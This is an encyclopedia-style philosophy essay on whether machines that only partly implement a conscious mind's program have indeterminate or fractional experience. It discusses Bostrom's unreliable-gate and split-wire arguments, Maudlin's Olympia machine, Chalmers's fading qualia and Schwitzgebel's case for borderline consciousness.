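# Indeterminate or fractional experience in systems that only partly implement a mind

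## What it is to implement a mind only in part

Some physical systems come close to running the program of a conscious mind without clearly running it. Philosophers have given two rival accounts of such a system. On one account, its experience is indeterminate, meaning there is no fact about whether it feels anything. On the other, its experience is fractional, meaning the system definitely has some fraction of an experience, such as 0.4, much as a jug can hold 0.4 of a litre. The dispute belongs to the philosophy of mind and draws heavily on the logic of vague words such as "bald" and "heap", which have no clear boundary. It also matters to ethics, because if a machine can suffer, its suffering presumably counts for something. Someone deciding whether to switch on a machine that only partly implements a mind needs to know what they would be bringing about.

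### Experience, and an assumption about programs

An experience, as the term is used here, is a state that there is something it is like to be in. Philosophers also call this phenomenal consciousness. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness*, defines it by example. Someone who pinches the back of one hand feels a mild pain, and someone who looks around the room has visual sensations. Experience is the obvious property that the pain and the sensations share, and that the processes keeping a walker balanced seem to lack. It differs from being awake and from reacting to one's surroundings. Lee, in *The Light & the Room*, points out that a dreaming or paralysed person may be neither awake nor reacting and still feel something.

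The two accounts assume that running a suitable program suffices for experience. This view is known as computationalism, and Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, adopts a weak form of it, on which a powerful enough digital computer running a suitable and very complex program would in fact have experiences. He does not need the link to be a necessary truth. Nobody has established that it holds even as a matter of fact, and the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle both argued against resting a theory of mind on computation. The assumption does narrow the question, because if running a certain program is enough for pain, the only difficulty about a machine that partly runs it is what counts as running it.

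### What implementation requires

A physical system implements a program when the system's causal organisation matches the program's structure. For example, an AND gate has two inputs and one output, each either 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. A circuit implements this gate if its voltages correspond to 0s and 1s, such as high for 1 and low for 0, and its input voltages produce the output voltage that the rule requires.

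Matching on one occasion is not enough, though. Suppose an AND gate's inputs are both high, and so its output is high. A wire permanently soldered to the high voltage would have given the same output, but the wire computes nothing. If one input had been low, the gate's output would have dropped and the wire's would not. Philosophers call claims about what would have happened otherwise counterfactuals, and the counterfactual condition on implementation is that other inputs would have produced the right other outputs. Similarly, *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) points out that a process does not multiply just because one can map a single run of it onto 3 × 3 = 9.

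Without the condition, implementation becomes far too easy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* describes a rock that warms in the sun from temperature T through T+1 and T+2 to T+3. If T and T+2 stand for 0, and T+1 and T+3 for 1, the rock goes through the sequence 0101. A NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, produces the same sequence when its output feeds back into its input. In 1988 Putnam argued along these lines that every ordinary open system implements every finite-state automaton, an abstract machine with a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them. Together with the assumption about programs, this implies that rocks have minds.

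Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that Putnam's mapping covers only one run of the automaton. If conditions had been slightly different, the rock would have done something else, so its transitions are not reliable. Chalmers also requires the system to mirror every transition in the automaton's table, including those that never occur on a given run. If it does not, he writes, the automaton is "not fully implemented". Rescorla (2016), in *A Theory of Computational Implementation*, has a rather different theory but also requires that a system "reliably transit" between computational states.

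The matter is still disputed. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, answered Chalmers with a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a finite period every open system implements the trace of a program, meaning the sequence of states the program passes through on one run. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes more recent work as an even stronger argument that implementation is trivial. Partial implementation, at least of the kind that comes from unreliable parts, needs the counterfactual condition. If only the trace mattered, a machine that passed through the right states by luck would implement the program fully.

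Even with the condition in place, the standard for implementation is somewhat vague. Chalmers requires the right transition "in all (or perhaps most) situations", but he doesn't specify how many situations count as most or how reliable the transitions must be, and it is hard to see what could make any particular number the right one.

### Three ways to fall short

Unreliable parts are the simplest case. Bostrom describes an AND gate that gives the right output with probability 0.99, whatever its inputs, and the wrong one with probability 0.01. Most people would still call that an AND gate. If the error rate rises to 0.5, the output is random and no longer depends on the inputs. A computer made of such gates will usually make mistakes at error rates far below that. With one error in a hundred, a run of a thousand gate operations is correct at every step about once in 23,000 tries. When a run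 does come out right, the machine has passed through every state in the program, though its parts had only a tendency, stronger or weaker depending on the error rate, to take it there.

Two copies of a computer can also be only partly separate. Suppose we slice every wire and gate of a copper-wired computer lengthways and slip a perfect insulator into the cut. What was one computer with rather thick wires is now two computers running the same program side by side. If the insulator sometimes lets current across, the result is something between one computer and two, because the halves can act independently only some of the time. The program is certainly running, but it is unclear whether it is running once or twice and so, if each run brings its own experience, how many experiences there are.

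Partial implementation need not involve chance. On global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when a system broadcasts it widely enough for other processes, such as memory and planning, to use it. In *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn't Always Be a Determinate Whole Number*, Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025) ask about information that reaches 85% of those processes. Every part of such a machine may work flawlessly, and the machine fully implements some program, but it only partly performs the function that, on this theory, produces experience.

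There is dispute over how to score a system's degree of implementation from 0 to 1. Raw accuracy is the wrong measure, because a coin toss gives the right output half the time and its degree of implementation ought to be 0. If accuracy is rescaled so that a coin toss scores 0 and a perfect gate scores 1, Bostrom's gate scores 0.98. But the chance that a thousand such operations all come out right is close to 0, and it is not obvious whether the degree of implementation should follow the single gate or the whole run. No one has a way to weigh errors per gate against the share of processes that a broadcast reaches, either.

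### From heaps to experiences

The word "implements" raises an old puzzle, which historians usually credit to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. One grain of wheat does not make a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn something that is not a heap into one. By repeating that step, we reach the false conclusion that a million grains do not make a heap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), the puzzle seems to arise because "heap" is vague, so that no single grain appears to make the difference. There are borderline cases between the clear heaps and the clear non-heaps, and on most theories of vagueness no fact settles which grain is decisive. Epistemicists disagree, and hold that vague words have exact boundaries which we cannot know.

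The same argument applies to a computer. Suppose its gates start out perfect and their error rate rises by one part in a million at each step. After 500,000 steps, each gate's output is as random as a coin toss. No single step seems to be the one at which the machine stops implementing its program, but if none is, then the machine with random gates implements it too. It is sensible to conclude that some machines in between are borderline cases, which neither clearly implement the program nor clearly fail to. If experience depends on implementation, an account of experience has to cover those machines as well.

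On the indeterminacy reading, a borderline implementation neither determinately has an experience nor determinately lacks one. Schwitzgebel argues that such cases are possible for consciousness in general, in animals as well as machines. On his view, being conscious is like being bald or green in that it can have borderline cases.

On the fractional reading, a borderline implementation determinately yields an amount of experience between none and one whole experience. Bostrom's example is a system that gives rise to 0.85 of a mind. A quantity can vary smoothly while every fact about it stays definite. Lee's comparison is with mass, which some things have more of than others, though whether a thing has mass is never a matter of degree.

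Fractional and indeterminate experience are easy to confuse, since both place a machine between conscious and not conscious. Schwitzgebel and Nelson distinguish them, though they argue only that at least one kind of in-between case is possible. If experience is fractional, the number of conscious subjects in a system might be exactly 0.3589, with no indeterminacy. If it is indeterminate, the number might be neither determinately zero nor determinately one, with no number in between being the right answer.

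### Ignorance, faintness and missing content

Both readings are also easy to confuse with uncertainty about whether a system has an experience. Lee notes that writers sometimes apply the phrase "borderline consciousness" to coma patients, and mean only that we are not sure whether the patients feel anything. A doctor may have a credence (degree of confidence) of 0.4 that her patient is in pain. She assumes there is an answer she doesn't know, and a full description of the patient's brain and the correct theory of consciousness should remove her doubt. A borderline implementation would remain borderline even if she had the same information about it. On the indeterminacy reading, there would be no further fact for her to find, and on the fractional reading, she would find that the system has a fraction of an experience.

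Epistemicists will object, because they take a borderline case to be a case of a certain kind of ignorance. Schwitzgebel rephrases the question for them, as whether "conscious" is more like "green", whose exact boundaries are hard to find and seldom matter, or more like "being in the lowest energy state", a property an electron either has or lacks.

A faint experience is different from an indeterminate or fractional one. The haze just after waking is murky, but there is definitely something it is like to be in it, and a dull ache is one whole ache. In Bostrom's proposal, the fraction measures the quantity of an experience and leaves its quality unchanged. The subject of 0.3 of a pain notices no difference, and it feels just as bad as a whole one. There is less pain only in the sense that there is less when one person suffers rather than two. This idea is strange and needs an argument.

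A subject whose experience loses some of its content is still one whole subject. Schwitzgebel and Nelson use the example of Marcel, Proust's narrator, who feels the warmth of his tea, tastes the madeleine crumbs in it and remembers his childhood in Combray. Without the warmth and the taste, Marcel would still be one conscious subject with less in his experience, not a third of a subject. Indeterminate content doesn't make it indeterminate whether there is an experience either. A person can picture a speckled hen without picturing any particular number of speckles, and the picturing is still determinately an experience.

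### The test machine

We can compare the two readings using an imaginary machine whose program, if fully implemented, would give one subject a welfare of −100. Welfare is how well or badly things go for a subject. The units are arbitrary, but −100 might stand for an hour of severe pain. Its gates are unreliable, but on this run they happen to give the right output every time. The machine's degree of implementation is 0.4.

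That last figure is a stipulated degree of implementation, not the probability that the machine is in pain or the severity of the pain. Nobody has measured it, and nobody could while the scale is in dispute. We also need a rule for converting a degree of implementation into an amount of experience. Schwitzgebel and Nelson point out that, even if a workspace of size 1,000 yielded no subject and one of size 2,000 yielded exactly one, the number of subjects might rise between the two in a straight line or along some curve. For the test machine, it is enough to use the simplest rule, that the amount of experience equals the degree of implementation.

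On the fractional reading, the test machine determinately has 0.4 of an experience of the full −100 pain. On the indeterminacy reading, there is no fact about whether it has an experience.

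## The argument for a fraction of an experience

Bostrom makes the main argument that a machine could have 0.4 of an experience. He starts with two brains that are in the same conscious state and are identical down to the last atom. Either there are two experiences that feel exactly the same, which he calls Duplication, or there is one experience that both brains support, which he calls Unification. He sets aside whether there would be one person or two. He arrives at fractions by assuming Duplication and asking when the second experience appears as one computer gradually becomes two.

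### Two brains, two experiences

Bostrom's first reason for Duplication is ethical. Suppose someone is about to copy a brain in severe pain. If Unification is true, the copy adds no pain, so if pain is all that matters here, there is no reason not to make it. He finds this far-fetched, because torturing someone doesn't become less wrong if an exact copy of the victim's brain state exists elsewhere.

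The problem is worse if the universe is infinite, as it may well be. Random processes have some tiny probability of producing a human brain in any given state, so an infinite universe almost certainly contains every possible human brain state, whatever we do. Unification would then imply that nobody can ever cause pain, since any pain they could cause would exist anyway.

His second reason is that Unification would undermine evidence from measurements. Cosmologists measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation, the faint glow left over from the early universe, at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe, some observers will measure 3.1 degrees even if the true figure is 2.7. We can normally ignore them because they are rare. But on Unification, any number of observers in exactly the same state share a single experience, so experiences of reading 3.1 would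 be just as common as experiences of reading 2.7. Our reading of 2.7 would then not be evidence that the temperature is 2.7.

Unification also makes each person's experience depend on distant brains. Someone's brain might start to produce experience at 10:32 pm, when it enters a state that no other brain has ever been in, and stop at 10:34, when it enters a state that a brain in another galaxy has already been in.

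The only explicit defender of Unification that Bostrom could find was the philosopher Arnold Zuboff, who imagined two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table. A surgeon swaps small pieces between them until all the matter has changed places. If you are one of the brains, there is no moment when you cross the table, yet you end up at the other end, so Zuboff concluded that you must have been at both ends all along. Duplication can still describe the whole operation as two experiences going on at once, whatever the case implies about where you are.

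The ethical argument is unusual because it infers what exists from what we should care about. Bostrom defends this by arguing that the question "one experience or two?" gets part of its meaning from its consequences for ethics and evidence, and that without them it might be merely about words. Someone who thinks the number of experiences is a plain fact will probably find the point about distant brains more persuasive.

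### From one computer to two

Bostrom imagines splitting the copper-wired computer in stages to find out when the second experience appears. At first, signals pass along each wire normally. He then imagines a plane running the length of each wire, which no current happens to cross. Next he slides a thin insulator into the plane. Finally he cuts through the insulator and moves the two halves far apart, adjusting the power so that each half has the current and voltage of the original.

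Duplication implies that there is one experience at the start and two at the end. Imagining a dividing plane can't have added an experience. Moving the halves apart can't have added one either, since they were already insulated and working as separate computers. So the second experience must have appeared when the insulator went in.

No current crossed the plane between the upper and lower halves of the wire before the insulator was added, and none crosses it afterwards. The insulator changes only what would have happened in other circumstances. Without it, if something had blocked the upper half, current would have flowed around the obstacle through the lower half. The insulator prevents this, so each half could have computed independently on its own inputs. Bostrom concludes that something like counterfactual dependence helps determine how many minds there are.

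We can insulate the computer gradually by doing it one part at a time, which he calls Case 1. If we double a single logic gate and let the two outputs merge immediately, we add no experience, because one gate computes far too little to support any. If we double more of the circuitry and keep it doubled for longer, the doubled part eventually becomes enough to produce some experience on its own. At that point a fragment of the original experience exists twice, perhaps the sound of a concert without the sight of it. Each fragment either has a complete duplicate or has none, and only the size and number of the duplicated fragments change.

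The other way is to insulate the whole computer at once, but imperfectly. Bostrom models a poor insulator as a set of chance devices, one at each component, that let a signal cross with probability P. P ranges from 0, which is perfect insulation, to 1, which is none. If each device is fixed as open or shut before the program starts, this amounts to insulating some parts and not others. In his Case 2b, the devices reset constantly and P is high, but by an enormous coincidence they all stay shut for the entire run, so the two halves never interact, though at any moment they easily might have.

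If we look only at what happened on this run, there seem to be two separate computers and so two experiences. Against this, Bostrom suggests that an implementation needs some degree of reliability, so a series of accidents that happens to resemble a computation is not one. But reliability comes in degrees, so it seems that duplication must too. In this case the entire experience is duplicated to some degree, and Bostrom asks whether there are then, say, 1.78 experiences, or whether it is indeterminate if there are one or two. The same difficulty arises for a single computer with unreliable parts, so rejecting Duplication does not avoid it.

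### Three lucky computers

The interesting runs of an unreliable computer are the ones where every part happens to give the right output. Bostrom describes three ways this could happen.

Suppose each gate has a reliable core and a chance device that sometimes disables the core and supplies a random output. If, by luck, no chance device switches on during a run, every core works, and Bostrom thinks we may judge that the machine has implemented the program, even though many things could have gone wrong.

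On another run of the same machine, some of the chance devices switch on but happen to supply the outputs that the cores would have given. He says that the machine has not implemented the program in this case, because some of its parts did not respond to their inputs at all and gave the right outputs only by chance.

These verdicts rely on a theory that explains implementation in terms of dispositions, the tendencies of physical parts to respond in certain ways. *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem* (Klein 2008) defends a theory of this kind. Roughly, a machine implements a program on a given run if its parts have the right dispositions and the run activates them. A disabled core has a disposition that the run does not activate.

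In the third computer there is no core to disable, because the gates are themselves probabilistic. Bostrom gives this table for a probabilistic AND gate:

| Inputs | Probability of output 0 | Probability of output 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0, 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 1, 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 1, 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The program requires each gate to be disposed to give the right output every time. Gates like these, including those in the test machine, have only a strong tendency to do so. Even when a machine gets through a run without an error, its gates never had the required disposition, although nothing has switched any disposition off.

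The difference between the kinds of gate would be hard to detect. For example, a gate whose core works 98% of the time, and which otherwise tosses a coin, also gives the right output 99% of the time. If a machine with such gates performs 1,000 operations and gets them all right, on average about ten of those outputs will have come from coin tosses. Only about one such run in 26,000 will have involved no coin tosses. (These figures are illustrative and do not come from Bostrom.) On Bostrom's verdicts, almost none of these error-free runs implement the program, yet a machine with probabilistic gates and the same error rate implements it to some degree on every error-free run. His verdicts therefore depend heavily on how a gate's errors arise. It also seems harsh to say that one lucky coin toss in a thousand operations prevents implementation.

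### From probabilistic gates to 0.85 of a mind

Bostrom now takes a series of machines whose probabilistic gates range from perfect to random, and on each he considers a run in which every output happens to be right. His argument has four premises:

1. The machine with perfect gates implements the program and has the experience. The machine with random gates does not implement it and has no experience.
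2. Between them, the reliability of the gates can fall in steps as small as we like.
3. All parts of the experience stand or fall together. Every gate is as unreliable as every other, so there is no reason for one fragment of the experience to survive while another disappears.
4. There is no exact reliability at which the whole experience vanishes, so that the slightest further drop would take us from all of it to none.

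The first two premises imply that the experience disappears somewhere along the series. The third rules out its disappearing piece by piece, as it could if we insulated a computer one part at a time, and the fourth rules out its disappearing all at once. Bostrom concludes that experience must come in degrees that don't affect how it feels. He considers calling this "intensity", but an intense pain feels different from a mild one, so he prefers "quantity". A machine somewhere in the series might produce 0.85 of a mind, and several such machines running the same program could together produce more than one mind.

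The quality of the experience stays the same because every machine in the series passes through the same states on its lucky run. If the program contains a step at which the subject judges that the pain is unbearable, that step occurs whether the gates are perfect or poor. The program contains no other step at which the subject judges that the pain is running out. Any change the subject could notice would have to alter the run, and the argument stipulates that the run is unaltered.

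Bostrom compares a smaller amount of pain to having one sufferer instead of two. This comparison depends on Duplication, because if Unification is true, two subjects in exactly the same state have no more pain than one. So although unreliable computers raise the puzzle on their own, his explanation of what a fraction of an experience is relies on Duplication.

He also warns against looking for fractional minds in more ordinary cases, such as infants, simple animals or people drifting off to sleep. Their experience may be fragmented and diffuse, which is a difference in quality. The amount may differ as well, but we can't separate the two in these cases.

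### Qualia that fade without anyone noticing

Bostrom uses the idea that the amount of experience can change unnoticed to answer an argument by Chalmers. Chalmers wanted to show that a silicon brain with the same fine-grained organisation as a human brain would have the same experiences. If it had none, we could turn a conscious brain into an unconscious one by replacing its neurons one at a time with silicon chips that did exactly what the neurons did. The person's qualia, the felt qualities of experience such as the redness of red, would have to disappear during the replacement.

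David Chalmers thinks qualia could not disappear suddenly as silicon chips gradually replace a person's neurons, because that would require an arbitrary break in the laws of nature unlike any we know of. If they faded instead, someone halfway through the process, whom Chalmers calls Joe, would see only a tepid pink when watching basketball players in bright red uniforms. But Joe's brain is organised just as before, so he says, and apparently believes, that he sees bright red. Chalmers finds it implausible that a rational person could be so wrong about his own experience when nothing is interfering with how his brain functions. He concludes that Joe's qualia don't fade and that the silicon brain has them too. In a similar case described by John Searle, the patient realises he is going blind and wants to say so, but hears his own voice say that he sees a red object.

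Bostrom proposes instead that Joe's red stays bright red but there is less and less of it. How things look to Joe hasn't changed, so he isn't failing to notice anything. The proposal shows that Chalmers overlooked a way in which qualia could fade, but, as Bostrom says, it does not refute the view that a silicon brain would have the same experiences.

Mogensen's *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2024) also rejects Chalmers's argument, but by appeal to indeterminacy. Mogensen finds Bostrom's reply incomplete. He argues that if the quality of the experience stays the same until its amount reaches zero at the end of the series, then rich and detailed experience disappears in a single step, a possibility that Chalmers dismissed and Bostrom did not defend. Bostrom could answer that the last step removes only a tiny amount of experience, so there is no large, sudden change. That answer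 seems reasonable if experience comes in amounts, but it won't persuade anyone who doubts that it does.

There is also a more basic problem with applying the idea to Joe. In the unreliable computers, the amount of experience falls because the gates get worse, but Joe's chips are as good as the neurons they replace. If running the right program is enough for experience, as Bostrom assumes throughout, Joe should keep all his experience to the end. A decline would require a different theory, perhaps one on which the amount of experience depends on the share of living tissue in the brain. The example of the unreliable computers gives no support to such a theory.

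### The step from "no cut-off" to a fraction

Even if all four premises are true, they don't establish that there is a fraction of an experience. They rule out a sudden loss of experience and a piecemeal one, but there may still be no fact about whether the experience occurs in some machines in the middle of the series. Schwitzgebel and Nelson, who list Bostrom's view among those similar to their own, accept either fractions or indeterminacy as a way to avoid a sudden jump. Bostrom mentions indeterminacy himself, and suggests that we could then adopt fractions as a sharper version of a vague concept. But this proposal about how to count gives no reason to think that the fractions already existed.

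He gives two replies to people who insist that an experience either occurs or doesn't. The first is that the machine changes gradually, so it would be arbitrary if the experience didn't too. But baldness also depends on something that changes gradually, and we don't usually conclude that a man with thinning hair is exactly 0.6 bald. The second is that, given Duplication, experience isn't all-or-nothing anyway, since there can be one, two or more copies of it. That is true, but it doesn't show that there can be a fraction of a copy, just as families can have one, two or more children but not a fraction of a child.

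The fractional reading has the advantage of drawing a non-arbitrary line between some experience and none. If any reliability above chance yields some experience, that line falls at pure chance. Bostrom notes that his view is compatible with epistemicism. Perhaps every system either has experience or doesn't, and those that have it have different amounts, as sticks have different lengths. The drawback is that a machine whose gates are barely better than coin tosses would have a small amount of experience whenever it completed a run by luck.

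### What fixes the number

Bostrom says that the amount of experience would vary smoothly with how deterministic the gates are, from one mind's worth when the gates are perfect to none when they are random. He gives 0.85 as an example value but no rule for calculating the amount. Many rules fit his description, at least roughly, and they give very different answers.

Suppose, in an example that is again not Bostrom's, that a run consists of 1,000 gate operations, each with a 99% chance of being right. We could use the chance of a faultless run. We could also rescale each gate's reliability so that a coin toss scores 0, then take the average or the product.

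| Rule for the amount of experience | Result |
|---|---|
| Chance that all 1,000 operations are right | about 0.00004 |
| Average of the rescaled reliabilities | 0.98 |
| Product of the rescaled reliabilities | about 0.000000002 |

This system is very nearly a whole subject if we average, but hardly a subject at all if we multiply. The gap is wider still for any realistic mind, which would need far more than 1,000 operations. With a billion operations and an error rate of one in a million, the average is 0.999998, while the chance of a faultless run and the product are both smaller than 10⁻⁴⁰⁰.

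All of these rules have odd consequences. A faultless run is possible even when every gate's output is random, and it's unclear why a run that did happen should contain less experience because it was unlikely. Multiplying also makes the fraction depend on how long the run lasts. If one minute of pain counts as 0.5 of an experience, three minutes on the same gates count as 0.125, so the longer run contains less pain in total (three minutes at 0.125 is 0.375, against 0.5 for the single minute). Applying the rule separately to each shortest stretch of computation that supports an experience would avoid this, but we would need to know how long such a stretch is.

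An average doesn't show where the errors occur. A run with 980 perfectly reliable operations and 20 random ones can have the same average reliability as a run of 1,000 slightly unreliable operations, even if the whole program depends on the 20 random ones.

The same disagreement applies to the test machine's figure of 0.4. For a run of 1,000 operations, averaging the rescaled reliabilities gives 0.4 when each gate is right 70% of the time, while multiplying them gives 0.4 when each gate is right about 99.95% of the time. Bostrom's argument gives us no way to choose between these two very different machines.

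### Whether only the actual run matters

A more radical objection is that a lucky run has the whole experience, however unreliable the parts. Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, argues that a conscious state at a time depends only on the physical activity going on at that time. Two systems with exactly the same physical activity therefore have the same experience, and an object that never moves or touches anything can make no difference to it. On its lucky run, the test machine does what a reliable machine would have done, so if only the actual activity matters, the machine is in the full −100 pain.

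Maudlin's argument involves two imaginary machines. The first, Klara, is a clockwork computer running a program that, on the computational theory, produces a toothache. Its memory is a row of water troughs, full for 1 and empty for 0. Maudlin takes one run of the program and rearranges the troughs in the order Klara visits them. The second machine has a simple arm that moves along this new row, filling and emptying troughs as Klara did. The arm isn't computing anything interesting, because it would make the same movements whatever the troughs contained.

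To meet the counterfactual condition, Maudlin puts a float in each trough and chains it to a copy of Klara. A wooden block holds each copy still at the appropriate point in the program. If a trough had contained something different, its float would have moved, the chain would have pulled out the block, and that copy of Klara would have taken over. Maudlin calls the whole machine Olympia. It meets the counterfactual condition completely, but on the actual run the arm moves along the troughs and every copy of Klara stays still.

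A computationalist has to say that Olympia has a toothache and that the arm on its own does not, although the same things happen in both cases. Maudlin adds a thin piece of metal between the gears of each motionless copy, so that the copy would jam if anything released it. Nothing touches the metal, but the computationalist has to say that the toothache is gone. Maudlin also imagines the chains slowly rusting. On the computationalist's view, the toothache should suddenly stop once the chains are too weak to pull out the blocks, even though nothing about the run has changed. He concludes that no computational theory of consciousness can be right.

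The fractional reading partly solves the problem of the rust. If the chains gradually become more likely to snap, the amount of toothache can gradually fall rather than stop suddenly. But this leaves the main objection unanswered, that a slack chain shouldn't affect a toothache at all.

Bostrom's split wire has the same feature as Olympia, since the insulator goes in where no current was flowing. If only activity matters, adding the insulator can't have created a second experience, so either the thick-wired computer had two experiences all along or the second began when the halves moved apart and the power changed. An online essay, *Double-thick transistors and other subjective phenomena*, starts from the same puzzle and asks whether a person running on a computer twice as thick has twice as much experience. Anyone who accepts Duplication and thinks only activity matters has to take that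 question seriously.

Maudlin's own position doesn't clearly imply that every lucky run produces a whole experience, either. He thinks parts of a brain must actually affect one another. In a footnote he discusses another of Zuboff's cases, in which someone cuts the connections between neurons and fits each neuron with a cartridge that fires it at the right moment. Maudlin says the neurons then no longer have any functional roles. Much the same is true of a gate that gives the right output by tossing a coin. A gate that is right 99% of the time does seem to respond to its input, but one that is right 51% of the time barely does. If one event can cause another to a greater or lesser degree, experience might come in degrees even on a view on which idle machinery doesn't matter.

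Some computationalists reject the claim about activity. *The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics* (2007) describes a tangled heap of electronic switches that form a cellular automaton, a grid in which each cell's next state depends on its neighbours. Watching the switches turn on and off would reveal little about the grid, but it could be reconstructed by tracing which switches affect which. This is a good reason to think that causal connections matter to what a system computes, but a weaker reason to think that idle connections do. According to *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, Klein has also pointed out that anaesthetics presumably work by blocking mechanisms that would otherwise have become active. But blocking those mechanisms also changes what happens in the brain, so the effect of anaesthetics can't show that unrealised possibilities matter by themselves.

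A more promising reply is to stop counting the idle machinery. On Klein's theory, a system can implement a program running on some inputs but not on others, and it doesn't need any extra structure for the inputs it never receives. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) proposes a similar condition, on which a counterfactual counts only if the component responsible for it is active on the actual run. The condition is meant to exclude both Olympia and the mere replay of a program's trace. (The paper describes Olympia's arm as the idle part, but in Maudlin's construction the arm does the work and the copies of Klara are idle.)

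These replies are stricter about what counts than Chalmers, who includes transitions that never occur, but they leave the argument for fractions largely intact. The test machine's gates are all active on its lucky run, and their tendency to make mistakes belongs to the gates themselves, not to separate, inactive machinery. The machine's unreliability can therefore still reduce its degree of implementation. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* reports a demand from Fekete and Edelman that anyone who makes experience depend on what a system could have done should explain how that dependence works. Bostrom's argument does not explain why a tendency to make mistakes should affect how much pain there is on a run without any mistakes.

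## The argument that it is indeterminate whether there is experience

Bostrom's argument leaves open the possibility that there is no fact about whether some machines in the middle of his series have an experience. Schwitzgebel gives a general argument that such cases exist. He starts by asking which things in the world are conscious, from frogs and garden snails to plants and machines, and considers every general form the answer could take.

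### Four possible answers

There are only four possibilities: nothing is conscious, everything is, a sharp line separates conscious things from the rest, or some things are borderline cases. Schwitzgebel accepts borderline cases because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

Eliminativists hold that nothing is conscious, perhaps because the concept of experience contains false assumptions, such as that experience is immaterial. Schwitzgebel replies that they still need a word for the property that distinguishes a felt pinch from the processes that keep a person balanced while walking. Some systems have that property and others don't, so eliminativists also have to say whether the line between them is sharp.

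Panpsychists, who hold that everything is conscious, down to single electrons, face the same question about combinations of particles. If every combination were a further conscious subject, each particle in a person's body would belong to about 10 to the power of 10⁷⁹ subjects. Most panpsychists will prefer to say that only some combinations are subjects, so they too must draw a line between the combinations that are subjects and those that are not.

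Experience might begin at a sharp line, much as cooling water shows little visible change and then suddenly turns solid. But many of water's properties change together when it freezes, so if experience began that way, we would expect memory, attention and behaviour to change together too. Schwitzgebel finds no such change across the animal kingdom or in the growth of a fetus. Falling asleep doesn't always bring one either, since people report dreams from several stages of sleep. In experiments where a second image quickly covers the first, most people see an image shown for 200 milliseconds and usually miss one shown for 30. At durations in between, they are often unsure whether there was anything to see.

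Someone could say that experience switches on suddenly while little else changes. In that case experience would hardly affect what we do or think, and we would have no evidence of where it begins.

Perhaps only a tiny bit of experience appears at the line between systems that lack experience and systems that have it. Schwitzgebel compares this to having one penny, which is very little money but definitely some. It is hard to find an animal with so little experience. Lizards have complex vision, so a lizard with any visual experience presumably sees more than a single grey dot. The same goes for ants and snails. If we keep looking for the minimum, we end up with systems as simple as a thermostat, which is close to panpsychism.

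The remaining option is that experience has borderline cases. The argument assumes naturalism, the view that experience depends on ordinary biological or functional properties. Nearly all the properties scientists have proposed as its basis, such as broadcasting information, representing oneself or learning flexibly, come in degrees. Schwitzgebel acknowledges that someone certain there are no borderline cases could use the same reasoning to reject naturalism.

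### The argument applied to unreliable computers

The same four answers are possible for the series of computers whose gates range from perfect to random. If running the right program suffices for experience, the machine with perfect gates is conscious, so "nothing" is wrong. "Everything" would mean that the machine with random gates is in severe pain. A panpsychist might attribute some dim experience to its electrons, but that is no reason to think there is a subject in severe pain when the machine isn't running the program that produces one.

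A sudden loss of experience is even harder to believe in this series of machines than in animals. Each step raises the error rate by one in a million, which reduces the chance of a faultless run of 1,000 gate operations by between 0.1% and 0.2% of its previous value. Machines on either side of the supposed line also do and report the same things when they run without faults.

Schwitzgebel's pennyworth of experience is an experience that has lost nearly all its content, but on Bostrom's view a machine whose gates are barely better than chance has a tiny amount of a fully detailed pain. The point about lizards doesn't count against Bostrom's view, and a cut-off at pure chance isn't arbitrary. So Schwitzgebel's argument gives a good reason to reject an arbitrary cut-off in the series but doesn't refute the fractional reading. The indeterminacy reading has the advantage of being less exotic,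 because we already accept borderline cases of baldness and greenness, whereas an amount of experience that nobody can feel is a new kind of quantity.

### Information that reaches only some processes

In *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)*, Schwitzgebel gives an example involving AI that starts from global workspace theory. On this theory, someone absorbed in a book consciously hears a distant car horn only once she attends to it and her brain broadcasts the sound. In the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene's version, information "ignites" suddenly and reaches either all of the brain's other processes or none. This would explain why human experience seems to be either present or absent.

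Engineers needn't build an AI system this way. A robot might send information about movement to one area and information about speech to another, with few connections between them. Some information might then reach enough processes to resemble a conscious perception in certain respects but too few to be a clear case of one. Schwitzgebel concludes that such information could be neither determinately conscious nor determinately nonconscious. The human brain may make such cases rare, but they could be common in a different architecture.

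Better gates would make the test machine a clear case, but they wouldn't help this one, because nothing in it goes wrong.

A sharp line is slightly more plausible here, because each process that gains access to the information may give the machine a new ability. Suppose there are 20 processes, and the seventeenth lets the machine talk about what it detects. Experience could begin there and make some difference to what the machine can do. But it is hard to see why speech should matter more than planning or memory, and the information may reach any of these processes only briefly or in part.

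The example doesn't depend entirely on global workspace theory. Schwitzgebel thinks most rival theories make indeterminacy at least as easy to accept. The exception is integrated information theory, in which consciousness depends on how far a system unifies information. Its axioms require experience to be determinate. He rejects the theory because he thinks its sharp boundaries have unacceptable consequences.

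### The intuition that experience is present or absent

Many philosophers find the idea of borderline experience unintelligible. If your visual field shrank to a grey dot, you would definitely still be having an experience until the dot disappeared, and there seems to be nothing halfway between a dot and no dot. Simon (2016), in *Vagueness and Zombies*, compares whether someone is conscious to whether a light is on, since even a very dim light is on.

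Peter Carruthers agrees in *4. The Negative Semantic Argument* (2020) that any mental state either is a conscious experience or isn't.

This intuition counts against the indeterminacy reading more than the fractional one. Simon allows that consciousness comes in degrees of intensity, as light does, but denies that it can be less than fully true that someone is conscious. A machine with 0.4 of an experience definitely has some experience, so it is fully true that the machine is conscious. Carruthers would reject both readings, because he thinks it makes no sense to talk of partial phenomenal consciousness.

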